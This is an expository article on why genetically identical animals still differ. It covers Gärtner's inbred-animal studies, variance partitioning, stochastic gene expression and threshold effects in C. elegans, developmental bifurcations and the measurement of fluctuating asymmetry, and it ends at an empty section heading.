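# Developmental noise and behavioral individuality among genetically identical organisms

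## The variation that remains when genes and environment are held constant

Genetically identical animals that grow up under the same conditions still differ in weight, activity and lifespan, and many of the differences last. As early as 1920, the geneticist Sewall Wright studied the white spotting on the coats of an inbred family of guinea pigs. Wright attributed about 3% of the variation to heredity, 5% to the environment and the other 92% to irregularities in development.

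This variation is a practical problem for people who run animal experiments, as well as a puzzle. *The Snark was a Boojum* recounts that methods textbooks in behavioral neuroscience advise researchers to fix the strain, cage, temperature, lighting and test procedure, on the expectation that the animals will vary less. Drug researchers have often assumed the same, although *Of Mice and Men* notes that individual laboratory rodents still differ in how they respond to a drug. Inbreeding does not always make bodies more uniform either. In *Shortcoming of the Mouse Model of Postoperative Ileus*, the length of the small intestine varied about as much, relative to its average, in inbred mice as in a stock that breeders keep genetically diverse. That comparison is rough because the researchers used animals left over from other experiments and the groups differed in age.

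An organism's *genotype* is the set of genes it carries. Its *phenotype* is anything one can observe or measure about it, from the length of a bone to the readiness to flee. A *clone* is a group of individuals that share one genotype because they descend from a single parent or a single fertilized egg without any reshuffling of genes; some crayfish, fish and aphids reproduce this way. An *inbred line* is nearly as uniform genetically, but takes many generations to produce. Breeders mate brothers with sisters, and each generation removes on average about a fifth of the remaining heterozygosity (the places in the genome where an animal carries two different versions of a gene). After forty generations practically none is left. *Isogenic* describes animals that have the same genes apart from rare new mutations, including members of a clone or an inbred line and identical twins.

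### Dividing up the variance

Variance is the usual measure of how widely a group is spread. One takes each animal's distance from the group average, squares it, and averages the squares. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is back in the original units. Quantitative geneticists divide the variance of a phenotype, V_P, into parts:

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_residual

Here V_G is the variance associated with differences in genotype, V_E is the variance associated with known differences in environment, and V_residual is whatever is left, from any cause. (Many textbooks count all non-genetic variance as environmental, so "environment" in the older literature often includes chance.) In an isogenic group, V_G is close to zero. If the housing is also uniform, V_E should be small, and nearly all the remaining variance is residual.

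The tempting next step is subtraction. Suppose body weight has a variance of 10 in a genetically mixed colony and 7 in an inbred line under the same roof. Then genes would seem to account for 3 of the 10. But the short equation holds only if two further terms are zero:

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_GE + 2Cov(G,E) + V_residual

V_GE is the variance due to interaction between genotype and environment. For example, a warm room may make one genotype more active and another less. Cov(G,E) is the covariance between genotype and environment, which arises when certain genotypes end up in certain environments more often than others do, as when heat-sensitive animals seek out cool places.

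That last example comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974 that is still the standard warning against reading too much into these equations. If two men lay bricks, Lewontin argued, one can count the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by volume makes no sense. Genes and environment work together like the second pair, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes. Dividing the variance doesn't solve this problem, because it describes only how far differences in genotype and in environment are associated with differences in phenotype, in one population under its existing conditions.

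A small calculation shows how misleading the description can be. In a hypothetical population, two equally common genotypes both have an activity score of 50 in a mild room, but in a hot room one scores 60 and the other 40. If 80% of the animals live in mild rooms, the variance of the whole population is 20. Moving every animal to a hot room removes all environmental variation, yet the variance rises to 100 because the hot room brings out a genetic difference that the mild one had hidden. Lewontin concluded that the apparent separation of causes is "a pure illusion" unless the effects of genes and environment simply add.

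Much of this difficulty disappears for a single isogenic line in a single environment. With only one genotype, genotype and environment cannot interact or covary, so the residual is the observed variance. The difficulty returns when the estimate is applied to another population or environment. A residual of 7 in one inbred line describes that line in those cages, and a neighboring mixed colony may well contain genotypes with larger or smaller residuals.

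### Gärtner's attempt to standardize animals

Klaus Gärtner, a German specialist in laboratory animals, made the best-known attempt to reduce the remaining variation. *A gerontological perspective on Klaus Gartner's discovery* (Martin, 2012) describes a twenty-year series of studies, much of it in German and perhaps little read abroad until Gärtner summarized it in a 1990 review.

*Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* (Whitelaw, Chong and colleagues, 2010) reports Gärtner's main results. Gärtner used inbred strains to reduce genetic variation and standardized husbandry to reduce environmental variation, but the spread in quantitative traits did not shrink significantly. Moving animals into the wild, where conditions vary far more, did not widen it. Gärtner estimated that the environment after birth accounted for only 20 to 30% of the range of body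 weights in inbred mice. The remaining 70 to 80% had no known origin, and Gärtner called it "the third component", alongside genes and environment.

The small effect of standardizing the environment is less strange than it sounds. If the environment supplies a quarter of the variance in body weight, removing every environmental difference would reduce the variance by 25% but the standard deviation by only 13%, which is easy to miss in a modest number of animals. The outdoor result is harder to explain this way. If life outdoors made the environmental part four times as large, the total variance would rise by 75% and the standard deviation by about a third, which ought to be visible. Perhaps the smallest and weakest animals died outdoors, which narrowed the range. Otherwise, it seems that much more varied surroundings had little effect on how much the animals differed.

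*The presence of bifurcations as a 'third component of individual differences'* (2012), a commentary on Gärtner's paper, also emphasizes how large the remaining variation is and what happened when Gärtner deliberately tried to change it. The existence of some variation is expected, since nobody controls an environment completely.

Gärtner also made identical twins in the laboratory, but accounts of the findings differ. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024), in *What makes each of us unique?*, describe how Gärtner split embryos at the eight-cell stage and placed each half in a different surrogate mother. They report that 70 to 80% of the variance in body weight in these experiments lay outside both genes and shared environment. Whitelaw and colleagues give the same figure for inbred mice, but as the share left unexplained by the environment after birth. That share can include the effects of anything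 that happened in the womb, or in the egg before that. The twin design alone does not exclude effects of the womb, because the two halves of an embryo develop in different surrogates, and any difference between the wombs becomes a difference between the twins. One account also refers to range and the other to variance, and a given percentage of the range is not the same percentage of the variance.

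In 1991, Gärtner and two colleagues tested the influence of the womb in cattle. They compared how much split-embryo twins differed in length and weight when one foster mother carried both and when two foster mothers carried one each. If the womb matters a great deal, twins carried by different mothers should differ more. The reviews repeat a figure of 70 to 80%, which Leao and colleagues give for body weight without separating the calves from the rodents, so it should not be read as the result of this comparison.

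It seems well established that most of the variation in body weight among Gärtner's inbred rodents did not come from differences in housing, feeding or handling after birth. Whitelaw and colleagues add that this and other work pointed to an origin early in development. The further claim that most of the variation came from chance is less secure. The percentage is also not fixed. The rats in Gärtner's review were 81 or 181 days old, and Martin, who studied aging, remarks that a gerontologist would treat the older group as the young adults. Martin thinks rats two or four times that age would have varied much more, even in body and organ weight.

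### Lasting differences and passing ones

Body weight changes slowly, so a single weighing is a fair guide to the animal. Behavior is different. A mouse may run a long way on Monday because it is a restless mouse, or because something startled it on Monday, and one test cannot distinguish the two. *Behavioral individuality* means differences in behavior between individuals that persist when someone measures the same individuals again. The usual measure of it is *repeatability*:

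repeatability = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

V_among is the variance among the animals' long-run averages, and V_within is the variance of each animal's measurements around its own average. Repeatability runs from 0, where there are no lasting differences between animals, to 1, where each animal's measurements never vary.

In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of inbred mice have the same total variance in the distance they run in a test. The variance is 100, so the standard deviation is 10 meters, and the groups look alike on any one day. In the first group, V_among is 80 and V_within is 20, so the repeatability is 0.8. In the second, V_among is 0 and V_within is 100, so the repeatability is 0. If a mouse from the first group runs 15 meters more than average today, the best guess for next week is 12 meters above average (0.8 × 15). For a mouse from the second group that runs the same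 distance today, the best guess is the average. An experimenter who tested each animal only once would find the same variability in both groups and could not tell whether either had lasting individual differences.

*Lifetime development of behavioural phenotype in the house mouse (Mus musculus)* reports a test with 40 females of one inbred strain. The researchers kept the light, temperature, humidity, bedding, diet, caretaker, experimenter and order of testing the same for all of them. They measured how far each mouse moved in five minutes in an open arena at 85 and 120 days of age. The distances varied considerably between mice at both ages, and the distance a mouse moved at 85 days predicted a small part of the variation at 120 days (R² = 0.13, p = 0.022).

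The R² of 0.13 understates the repeatability. R² is the share of the variance in one test that the other test predicts, and each test is affected by its own temporary disturbances. The two tests share V_among, so if their variances are equal, the correlation between them is an estimate of repeatability. Here it is about 0.36, which means that roughly a third of the variation on a given day came from lasting differences between the mice. With 40 animals, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.60.

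Repeatability measures how well differences last but does not identify their cause. These mice came from a commercial breeder at 28 days old. If some had come from a crowded litter or had an inattentive mother, the effect could have persisted through both tests and counted toward V_among, just as the effect of a chance event in the embryo would.

### What the residual can contain

Lewontin ended the equation for a single individual with a term, *e*, for "any individual deviation not already consciously accounted for", and gave measurement error and developmental noise as examples. The word "consciously" matters because the residual depends on what the experimenter thought to control.

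Unnoticed differences in the environment are the hardest source of variation to rule out. *Ten Points to Improve Reproducibility and Translation of Animal Research* describes a well-known experiment in which John Crabbe in Portland and colleagues in Edmonton and Albany tested eight inbred strains of mice in all three laboratories. They used identical apparatus and matched conditions down to the food manufacturer, but the strains' activity levels still differed between laboratories. Something they had not matched must have differed too. Two cages in one room, or two places in the same cage, may also differ in ways that nobody records.

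Animals also make part of their own environment. *Structured evaluation of rodent behavioral tests used in drug discovery research* points out that individuals that prefer different activities then have different experiences, so variability may grow with time. A chance event in the brain might make one mouse slightly bolder, so that it explores more and learns more. Whether the later difference counts as noise or environment is partly a matter of definition.

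Maternal effects are influences of the mother other than the genes she passes on. Some rodent mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others do, and the pups that receive more of this care grow into adults that react differently to stress and do better in a water maze. The females among them tend to give their own pups the same care, so the difference can pass down an inbred line without any difference in genes. Before birth, embryos are also exposed to sex hormones released by littermates close to them in the womb. Whitelaw and colleagues compared only littermates that one mother had raised in one cage, which removes differences between mothers but not differences in the pups' positions in the womb or their luck in getting to a teat.

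Because of new mutations, "isogenic" organisms are never quite genetically identical. Inbred animals can still differ in short DNA repeats, whose number of copies changes easily. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* reports that identical twins differ by an average of 5.2 mutations from early development, in a genome of some three billion letters. So few changes are unlikely to explain much of the variation in weight or behavior, though one of them might matter in a particular pair.

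Measurement error is easier to handle. Errors that vary independently from one measurement to the next, such as mistakes in using a stopwatch, contribute to V_within. Repeated measurements show the combined size of these errors and the animal's own fluctuations. Errors that consistently affect the same animals are a bigger problem. If the scale in one room always reads high, the animals in that room will seem consistently heavier than the others.

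Developmental noise proper is the variation that arises from chance molecular and cellular events as an organism grows. In whole animals, researchers usually estimate it as the variation that remains after they have controlled or estimated the other sources they can identify. The remainder in a well-run experiment is therefore best treated as an upper limit on developmental noise, which falls as researchers better control differences between mothers, differences between cages, and measurement error.

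## Developmental noise and its sources

Developmental noise is variation among individuals that arises from chance events inside the developing organism. For example, a cell may happen to make few copies of a protein, or a migrating cell may stop short of its usual place. Developmental noise doesn't include the effects of chance events outside the organism, or responses that any animal with the same genes would make to the same conditions.

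A honeybee larva fed royal jelly becomes a queen, while a larva with the same genes fed pollen becomes a worker. This is an example of *plasticity*, in which one genotype produces different phenotypes in different environments. In *Stochastic developmental variation, an epigenetic source of phenotypic diversity*, Günter Vogt (2015) reserves the term "stochastic developmental variation" for the different phenotypes that one genotype produces in a single environment. The amount of this variation can depend on the environment. Vogt cites measurements by Gärtner in which rats with the same genes, sex and age varied more in kidney weight in some environments than in others.

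Maternal effects also begin outside the embryo, but the boundary is less clear in the egg, which the mother supplies with RNA and protein before fertilization. A chance difference in how much each egg receives is noise in the mother's body and a maternal effect in the offspring. Somatic mutations are changes in a body cell's DNA that the cell's descendants inherit. They would fit the definition of noise on a literal reading, but Vogt counts mutation as genetic variation because it alters the DNA sequence. Chance changes in the chemical marks on DNA count as noise because they affect gene activity without altering the sequence.

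Small differences in surroundings are harder to classify. Suppose two crayfish from one clone share a tank, and one happens to find a food pellet first. It grows a little faster, reaches the next pellet sooner, and is soon much larger than the other. Under the narrow definition, this difference is environmental, because the pellet was outside the animal and growing in response to food is plasticity. Vogt counts such effects as developmental variation. Vogt uses "environment" to mean external conditions shared by the whole tank, such as temperature, water and food, and treats development as continuing through adult life. Vogt's examples include the differences that grow when one clone-mate eats slightly more than another, and even those that follow when a crayfish loses a limb by chance.

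The choice of definition can change the result of a study. If body weight in a tank of clones had a variance of 100, with 40 from events in the embryo, 50 from luck in finding food and 10 from measurement error, developmental noise would be 40 in the narrow sense and 90 in Vogt's. Raising each animal alone on a fixed ration would reduce the second figure to 40, although nothing about the embryos would have changed. One argument for Vogt's wider definition is that an internal accident can also affect which animal finds the food first, and researchers cannot then cleanly separate the internal cause from the external one.

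### Small numbers and bursts

To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA and then uses the copies to build proteins. Both steps depend on chance collisions between molecules. The resulting random variation averages out when very large numbers of molecules are involved, but a cell has only one or two copies of most genes, and in yeast most active genes have on average no more than about one RNA copy per cell.

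If molecules appear and disappear independently at constant average rates, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. For an average of *n* molecules per cell, the standard deviation is therefore √n. The relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1/√n, or about 32% for 10 molecules, 10% for 100 and 3% for 1,000.

Cells are often noisier than they would be if they made molecules one at a time, because genes work in bursts. Raj and van Oudenaarden (2008), in *Stochastic gene expression and its consequences*, describe genes that switch at random between an active state, in which the cell makes many RNA copies, and an inactive one. Each RNA copy can yield a batch of proteins. Suppose a cell makes 100 molecules on average, in batches of 10. The number of batches varies randomly around an average of 10, so the relative spread is 32%,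 compared with 10% if the molecules were made one at a time. In mammalian cells the bursts can be rare and large, perhaps because the packaging around the DNA has to loosen before the cell can read a gene. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to burst together, which fits this explanation, but Raj and van Oudenaarden regarded the cause as unsettled.

*Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (Elowitz et al., 2002) showed that the reading of a gene is itself random, which cannot be concluded just from seeing that cells differ. The researchers gave the bacterium *E. coli* two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, with identical control sequences. If a cell has plenty of the machinery for reading genes, both colors should be bright. Variation that the two colors share is *extrinsic noise*, which comes from differences between cells. Variation between the two colors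 within one cell is *intrinsic noise*, which comes from the random events of reading each gene. The square of the total noise is the sum of the squares of extrinsic and intrinsic noise.

When the genes were fully active, intrinsic and extrinsic noise were each about 5%, and total noise was about 8%. In ordinary strains, which contain a protein that represses these genes, the cells made only 3 to 6% as much fluorescent protein, and total noise rose to about 40%. Both components rose roughly fivefold. The intrinsic increase is close to what the counting rule predicts, since a 17- to 33-fold drop in the number of molecules should multiply the relative spread by about four to six. Adding a chemical that disables the repressor brought the noise back down.

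These fluctuations are brief. Raj and van Oudenaarden cite later measurements in bacteria, in which intrinsic fluctuations lasted less than nine minutes and extrinsic ones about forty. In an animal with billions of cells, such differences should cancel out almost completely. But they can have lasting effects if they occur while the embryo has very few cells, or if some process makes them permanent.

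One such event occurs early in the development of female mammals, when each cell of the embryo permanently shuts down one of its two X chromosomes at random. All the cell's descendants keep the same one shut. Quanta Magazine's *Nature Versus Nurture?* reports that in nine-banded armadillos, which are born as identical quadruplets, this happens when the embryo has only about 25 cells. If each of 25 cells independently has an even chance of keeping the father's X active, the share that do has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so one sister could easily have 40% and another 60%. With 10,000 cells, the standard deviation would be half a point.

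### When a variable signal meets a threshold

A mutation has *incomplete penetrance* when only some of its carriers show the effect. The carriers may differ in their other genes or in their surroundings, but incomplete penetrance also occurs in isogenic animals under uniform conditions. Raj, Rifkin and colleagues (2010), in *Variability in gene expression underlies incomplete penetrance*, traced one case to the level of single molecules.

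The intestine of the worm *C. elegans* has 20 cells, which all descend from one cell of the early embryo. A short chain of genes controls its formation. The first, *skn-1*, activates several others, including *end-3* and *end-1*. Either of these can turn on *elt-2*, which activates hundreds of intestinal genes and also keeps itself on. When *skn-1* is damaged, most embryos fail to form an intestine, but some succeed.

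The researchers used fluorescent probes that made each RNA molecule visible as a spot, and counted the spots in hundreds of embryos. In normal worms, the relative spread in the number of *end-1* transcripts (RNA copies of the gene) was 16%. In the mutants, it was 60 to 68%, and *elt-2* depended almost entirely on *end-1* because *end-3* was scarce. The *end-1* counts varied widely, but *elt-2* was either fully on or off. It came on only in embryos that had enough *end-1* transcripts at the right stage. This threshold was about 250 transcripts in two of the mutant strains and 143 in a third. *elt-2* failed to come on less often in the third strain, although its *end-1* counts did not differ significantly from those of the other two, so the lower failure rate came mainly from the lower threshold.

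The share of embryos that fail depends on both the spread in transcript counts and the threshold. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that embryos need 200 transcripts and that their counts follow a bell curve with an average of 300. If the standard deviation is 16% of the average, about 2% of embryos fail. If it is 60%, about 29% fail, although the average has not changed. More noise can also help when the average is below the threshold. If the average were only 100, practically every embryo would fail with the smaller spread, but about 5% would succeed with the larger one.

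Raj and colleagues also looked for the source of the noise. The mother supplies the embryo's *skn-1* transcripts, so an uneven supply could have been responsible, but they found evidence against this. They suspected instead that the DNA packaging around *end-1* loosened only occasionally in the mutants. When they reduced a protein that keeps the packaging tight, *end-1* became less variable and nearly every embryo past the 100-cell stage turned on *elt-2*. This treatment also raised the average amount of *end-1*, so the rescue can't be attributed to lower noise alone. Counting transcripts required killing the embryos, so the researchers inferred the sequence of events from different embryos at different ages. Even so, the study connects molecule counts to a developmental outcome much more directly than most work on whole animals does.

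In normal worms the intestine forms every time. *end-3* and *end-1* back each other up, and deleting *end-3* leaves only about 5% of animals without an intestine. Noisy gene expression therefore doesn't always make animals differ. In *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, Jenkins (2024) regards chance variation combined with a threshold as the primary cause of incomplete penetrance in isogenic organisms. Jenkins adds that thresholds are much harder to find for complex body shapes, where cause and effect are far apart in time.

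### How a small difference becomes a large one

A gene that keeps itself on, as *elt-2* does, can have two stable states. Suppose a protein activates its own gene, so that a cell makes one molecule an hour when it has fewer than 50 and ten an hour when it has more. The cell also loses 10% of the protein every hour. A cell that starts with 49 molecules loses 4.9 and gains 1 in the first hour, which leaves 45.1, and keeps declining toward 10. A cell that starts with 51 loses 5.1 and gains 10, which brings it to 55.9, and keeps rising toward 100. The difference between the cells grows from 2 molecules toward 90, and small fluctuations can no longer reverse it.

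*Why all MODY variants in transcription factor genes are dominantly inherited* applies this reasoning to MODY, an inherited form of diabetes. Several of the genes involved activate themselves. One damaged copy may bring a carrier close to the threshold, so that chance fluctuations leave some carriers below it and others above. This is a hypothesis. Human carriers also differ in their other genes, which the paper describes as a major influence on who becomes ill.

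Neighboring cells can form a similar switch. Two cells may start out alike, each sending a signal that blocks a particular fate in the other and weakens the other's signal. If one cell happens to signal slightly more strongly, its neighbor signals less, which lets the first cell signal more strongly still. Soon the first cell has taken on the fate and the other no longer can. Elowitz and colleagues mention feedback of this general kind as a way for small initial asymmetries to determine cell fates. Chance differences in development also affect which connections form between certain nerve cells in the fly brain.

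Such interactions can produce a pattern across a whole tissue. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1952 that two substances that react and diffuse can make spots or stripes in a tissue that starts out almost uniform. In a common version of this process, an activator increases production of both itself and an inhibitor, which spreads faster. Wherever there is slightly more activator by chance, more builds up. The inhibitor spreads outward and prevents other peaks from forming nearby, but farther away its concentration is too low to stop them. The rates of reaction and diffusion set the typical distance between spots, while the initial irregularities determine where each spot forms. Clones with the same rates should therefore have the same kind of pattern, with the spots in different places.

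Vogt thinks patterning of this kind probably accounts for many differences among clones, including the color patterns of marbled crayfish. Other processes can also make patterns vary. In vertebrates, pigment cells migrate through the skin from near the embryo's back, and chance has more influence the farther they go. This may be why the coats of cloned cattle vary more on the legs than near the backbone. Human fingerprints form when the outer skin buckles between about the 10th and 16th weeks of pregnancy, and small irregularities affect the resulting pattern.

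Chance can affect what individual cells become without making the whole body variable. Vogt describes the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, whose separate cells gather into a small body with spores on a stalk. The fraction of cells that become spores usually has a relative spread below 5%, but the relative spread can reach 24.5% for the stalk and 100% for the disc at its base.

### Bifurcations as a third source of differences

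A *bifurcation* is a point at which a gradual change takes a system from one stable outcome to two or more. If the protein in the example above did not activate its own gene, every cell would settle at 10 molecules. Once self-activation becomes strong enough, a second stable state appears, and small differences between cells can determine which state each cell settles in.

Molenaar, Boomsma and Dolan (1993) proposed in *A third source of developmental differences* that nonlinear processes in development, whose effects are out of proportion to their causes, create individual differences in addition to those from genes and environment. Molenaar and Raijmakers (1999) later argued in *Additional aspects of third source variation for the genetic analysis* that the human genome contains far too little information to specify every connection in the brain, so the brain must partly organize itself.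 Minute differences between two genetically identical embryos may become large when the embryos reach a bifurcation, a point where development can take different paths. Twin studies would count these differences as environmental, because they attribute any difference between identical twins raised together to the environment.

To explore the idea, both its supporters and its critics used the logistic equation:

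x(next) = k · x · (1 − x)

Here *x* is the state of a trait, between 0 and 1, and *k* is a constant representing the rules of development. With k = 2.5, any starting value strictly between 0 and 1 leads to 0.6, so twins become alike. With k = 3.2, *x* eventually alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, and two twins can stay permanently out of step. Above about 3.57 the equation can become chaotic, so tiny differences keep growing. At k = 4 a small difference doubles on average at every step, so a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps.

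Molenaar and Raijmakers simulated 100 pairs of identical twins and 100 pairs of fraternal twins with an average *k* of 3.8. Genes determined *k* completely and accounted for 99.9999% of the variance in the starting values. By step 50, the estimated *heritability* of the trait (the share of its variance associated with genetic differences) was only 0.12. The genes still had an influence, because when the researchers estimated *k* from the second half of each simulated individual's series, where the heritability of the trait was about zero, the heritability of *k* was 1.0. They ran each simulation only once. *Nonlinear epigenetic variance* (2010) used a more lifelike model, of growing networks of nerve cells, and there too the usual twin analysis attributed the extra variance to the nonshared environment.

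In *Some implications of chaos theory for the genetic analysis of human development*, Eaves, Kirk and colleagues (1999) regarded chaos as a source of environmental variation and saw no need for a third category alongside genes and environment. This is mostly a matter of terminology, because "environment" in their models includes everything that isn't genetic. They also concluded from twin data that the role of chaos in development is probably quite limited. In their simulations, chaos reduced high correlations much less than moderate ones, so if chaos were important, identical twins should often be very similar while fraternal twins are hardly similar at all. Some measurements of brain waves fit this pattern. More often, however, the correlation for identical twins is about twice that for fraternal twins, and for many personality traits and attitudes the identical-twin correlation settles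 at 0.4 to 0.6.

Molenaar and Raijmakers replied that the pattern Eaves and colleagues were looking for is temporary, and that both correlations eventually fall to nearly zero. That doesn't help much, because adult identical twins clearly resemble each other. The twin data therefore seem to count against continuing chaos as a general account of development, but they are much less of a problem for bifurcations that happen once. A cell or a circuit can settle into one of two stable states and stay there, as *elt-2* does, while most of the organism develops as expected from its genes.

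### True chance or unknown causes

The chaotic equation contains no randomness, yet its results can look like noise. Developmental noise could therefore be true chance or only the effect of causes that nobody has identified. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people can always attribute such variation to "some environmental factor that you didn't know about."

The objection is serious if the unknown factor is outside the animal, because then the variation isn't developmental noise and a better experiment would reduce it. The two-color experiment rules out such a factor as the source of intrinsic noise in bacteria, since both genes were in the same cell and shared its temperature, food and history. Researchers can't run the same test on behavior, because each animal has only one temperament, so they have to rely on controlling the surroundings as closely as they can.

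If the unknown causes are inside the organism, it matters much less whether they are truly random. Every collision between molecules may follow from their earlier positions and speeds, but Molenaar and Raijmakers point out that giving two organisms exactly the same starting concentration of an enzyme would take an infinite amount of information, so "equal" embryos always differ slightly. A count of ten independent molecules has a relative spread of 32% whether or not the collisions are predetermined, and a mutant worm embryo with 140 *end-1* transcripts falls short of a threshold of 250 whatever caused the shortage. In either case, researchers could not tell from the animals' genes or the conditions in their cages which of them will turn out differently.

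The answer affects how much anyone could eventually predict. If the differences have definite causes, better measurements early in life could in principle make more and more of the noise predictable, whereas true chance would set a limit that no measurement could overcome. Biologists are far from that limit for whole animals, and either way, some prediction is possible once a chance event has happened. In the mutant worms, for instance, a count of *end-1* transcripts at the right stage predicts whether an embryo will turn on *elt-2* much better than its genotype does.

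## Fluctuating asymmetry as a measure of developmental stability

The two-color experiment in bacteria compared two copies of a gene in one cell. Biologists can make a similar comparison in whole animals by measuring the left and right sides. A fly's two wings have the same genes and grow at the same temperature on the same food, so neither heredity nor the surroundings can easily explain why one is slightly longer. *How accurate is the phenotype?* (Babbitt 2008) describes the two sides of an aphid as independent developments of one phenotype under identical conditions.

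*Fluctuating asymmetry* is the pattern of small random differences between left and right that average to zero across a population. According to Palmer, in *Waltzing with Asymmetry* (1996), the measure is attractive because biologists know what a perfect result would be. They can't tell how long a particular fly's wings should have been, but they know the two should match. The method doesn't require clones, because each animal serves as its own genetic control. Symmetry also needs no special mechanism, because a cell's fate depends on its position from head to tail, from back to belly and outward from the midline, none of which distinguishes left from right. The same instructions therefore produce mirror-image structures, apart from errors.

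Animals also correct some of their errors as they develop. *Developmental stability* is how well an organism's development resists internal noise. A large left-right difference may mean that there was a lot of noise or that the animal corrected little of it. Houle treats noise and correction together in *A simple model of the relationship between asymmetry and developmental stability* (2000) because researchers can rarely tell them apart.

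Asymmetry also misses any noise that affects both sides alike. Suppose wing length in a clone has a variance of 10, of which 8 comes from chance events that lengthen or shorten both wings together and 2 from events that affect each wing separately. The variance of the left-right difference is then 4 (2 from each wing), and halving it recovers only the 2. A chance event in the early embryo, before the sides form, could affect both wings together. The method is of limited use for behavior because a trait like temperament has no left and right sides to compare, although researchers have found left-right wiring differences in fly brains that correlate with differences in behavior.

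### Three patterns of left-right difference

Let R and L be the sizes of a trait on the right and left. In fluctuating asymmetry, the values of R − L form a bell curve centered on zero. In *directional asymmetry*, one side is usually larger, so the curve is not centered on zero. Human right arms, for example, are on average longer than left arms, while left legs are somewhat longer than right legs. In *antisymmetry*, the sides usually differ, but either may be larger, so the curve is unusually broad or has two humps with a dip at zero. Male fiddler crabs, for example, have one claw much larger than the other, and it is on the right in about half of them.

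An artery in the marbled crayfish, an all-female species that reproduces by cloning, shows the last pattern. It runs from the heart to the underside of the body and has to pass the gut. Vogt, Wirkner and Richter (2009), in *Symmetry variation in the heart-descending artery system of the parthenogenetic marbled crayfish*, cut 133 juveniles into thin sections to trace its path. The artery passed the gut on the left in 50.4% of the animals and on the right in 45.1%. In the other six animals (4.5%), it split in two, and one branch passed on each side of the gut before they rejoined below it. The paired arteries elsewhere in the heart region did not vary in this way.

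Because the animals had the same genes and grew up under the same conditions, Vogt and colleagues attributed the variation to development. Of the 127 crayfish with a one-sided artery, 53% had it on the left. If both sides were equally likely, a result at least that far from 50% would occur more than half the time, so noise probably determines the side. But this is not fluctuating asymmetry, because nearly symmetrical animals are the rarest here, and in fluctuating asymmetry they would be the most common. The size of the left-right difference therefore can't be used to measure instability, and a crayfish with a complete artery on the left has not developed less precisely than one with two half-sized branches.

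Antisymmetry suggests a switch like those that can form between neighboring cells, in which the side with a slight early lead suppresses the other. Palmer describes evidence for this in some crustaceans, where the larger claw appears to inhibit the other through the nervous system. Competition between two early branches would also explain the crayfish artery, but this is a guess.

The sense organs of the marbled crayfish come closer to fluctuating asymmetry. In 168 juveniles, the numbers of smell and taste organs on the two sides mostly differed by less than 3% after scaling for the total, and the average difference was only about −0.3%. In one crayfish, the side with more smell organs changed twice between the 6th and 14th stages of growth, so a single count would have recorded a temporary state, as a single behavioral test can. Palmer reports that in some crabs, by contrast, the differences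 between left and right limbs keep roughly the same size and direction as the animal grows.

### Measuring a difference of one percent

Fluctuating asymmetry is usually measured by either the average of |R − L|, the difference with its sign ignored, or the variance of R − L. If five animals have differences of +3, −1, 0, −4 and +2 hundredths of a millimeter, the average of R − L is 0, the average of |R − L| is 2 and the variance is 6. If R − L follows a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation σ, the average of |R − L| is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so in a large sample the two indices give nearly the same information.

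The average of |R − L| overstates developmental noise when a trait shows directional asymmetry, meaning that one side is larger on average across the population. If right arms are 3 mm longer than left arms on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the average of |R − L| is about 3 mm, nearly all of which is the normal human pattern rather than noise. The variance of R − L is more reliable because it measures spread around the average difference. Both indices can mislead when a trait shows antisymmetry, in which one side is usually larger but the larger side varies among individuals.

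Larger structures often differ more between the right and left sides, so researchers may divide |R − L| by the average of R and L, or use log R − log L. A difference of 1 mm in a 100 mm bone then counts the same as 0.1 mm in a 10 mm bone. If the differences don't grow with size, this correction makes small animals look unstable. Palmer's widely used primer, *Fluctuating asymmetry analyses* (1994), therefore advises researchers to test for dependence on size first and to check afterward that the correction has removed it.

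Measurement error is a worse problem in studies of fluctuating asymmetry than in most of biology. The differences between left and right sides are typically 1% of the trait's size or less, and careless measurement also produces random differences centered on zero. Van Dongen (1998), in *The distribution of individual fluctuating asymmetry*, cites a calculation in which a 5% error raised the average of |R − L| from 1.09 to 1.33, an overestimate of 22%.

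Richard Palmer and Curtis Strobeck set out the standard remedy in 1986. One measures each side of each animal at least twice, without looking at the earlier result, and then uses an analysis of variance to divide the variation into four parts:

- differences between individuals, some of which are simply larger than others
- the average difference between the sides, which is directional asymmetry
- the interaction between individual and side, meaning that the left-right difference varies from one animal to the next
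- disagreement between repeated measurements of the same side, which is measurement error

The interaction is the part that contains fluctuating asymmetry, but it also contains some measurement error, which one subtracts:

variance of one side = (MS_interaction − MS_error) / M

M is the number of measurements per side. MS is the mean square, a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent comparisons in it. The variance of R − L is twice the result, because both sides vary.

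*When European meets African honeybees (Apis mellifera L.) in the tropics* applied the method to the wings of 36 bees. The researchers photographed each wing twice and marked the reference points twice on each photograph, which gave four measurements per wing. For wing size, the mean square was 13,166 for the interaction and 203 for repeated photographs. The variance of one side is therefore (13,166 − 203)/4, or about 3,240, and the variance of R − L is about 6,480. Measuring each wing only once would have inflated that variance by about 3%, and the researchers accordingly measured the rest of their bees once. Left and right wings did not differ in average size (p = 0.50), so there was no sign of directional asymmetry.

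Measurements of fluctuating asymmetry can differ widely between observers. Kozlov (2015), in *How reproducible are the measurements of leaf fluctuating asymmetry?*, asked 31 scientists with experience in the field to measure scanned images of the same 100 birch leaves. Reproducibility across participants was only 0.074. One participant's median asymmetry was zero, while another's was more than 7%. Repeated measurements by one person would not have revealed this disagreement, because they show only how consistent that person is. Van Dongen, Molenberghs and Matthysen (1999), in *The statistical analysis of fluctuating asymmetry*, stress that repeated measurements must be independent, and Kozlov's result suggests that at least some should come from a second observer.

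The subtraction doesn't remove antisymmetry, which also contributes to the interaction term. Detecting it requires examining the shape of the distribution of R − L, and the usual tests often miss weak antisymmetry.

### One trait in one animal

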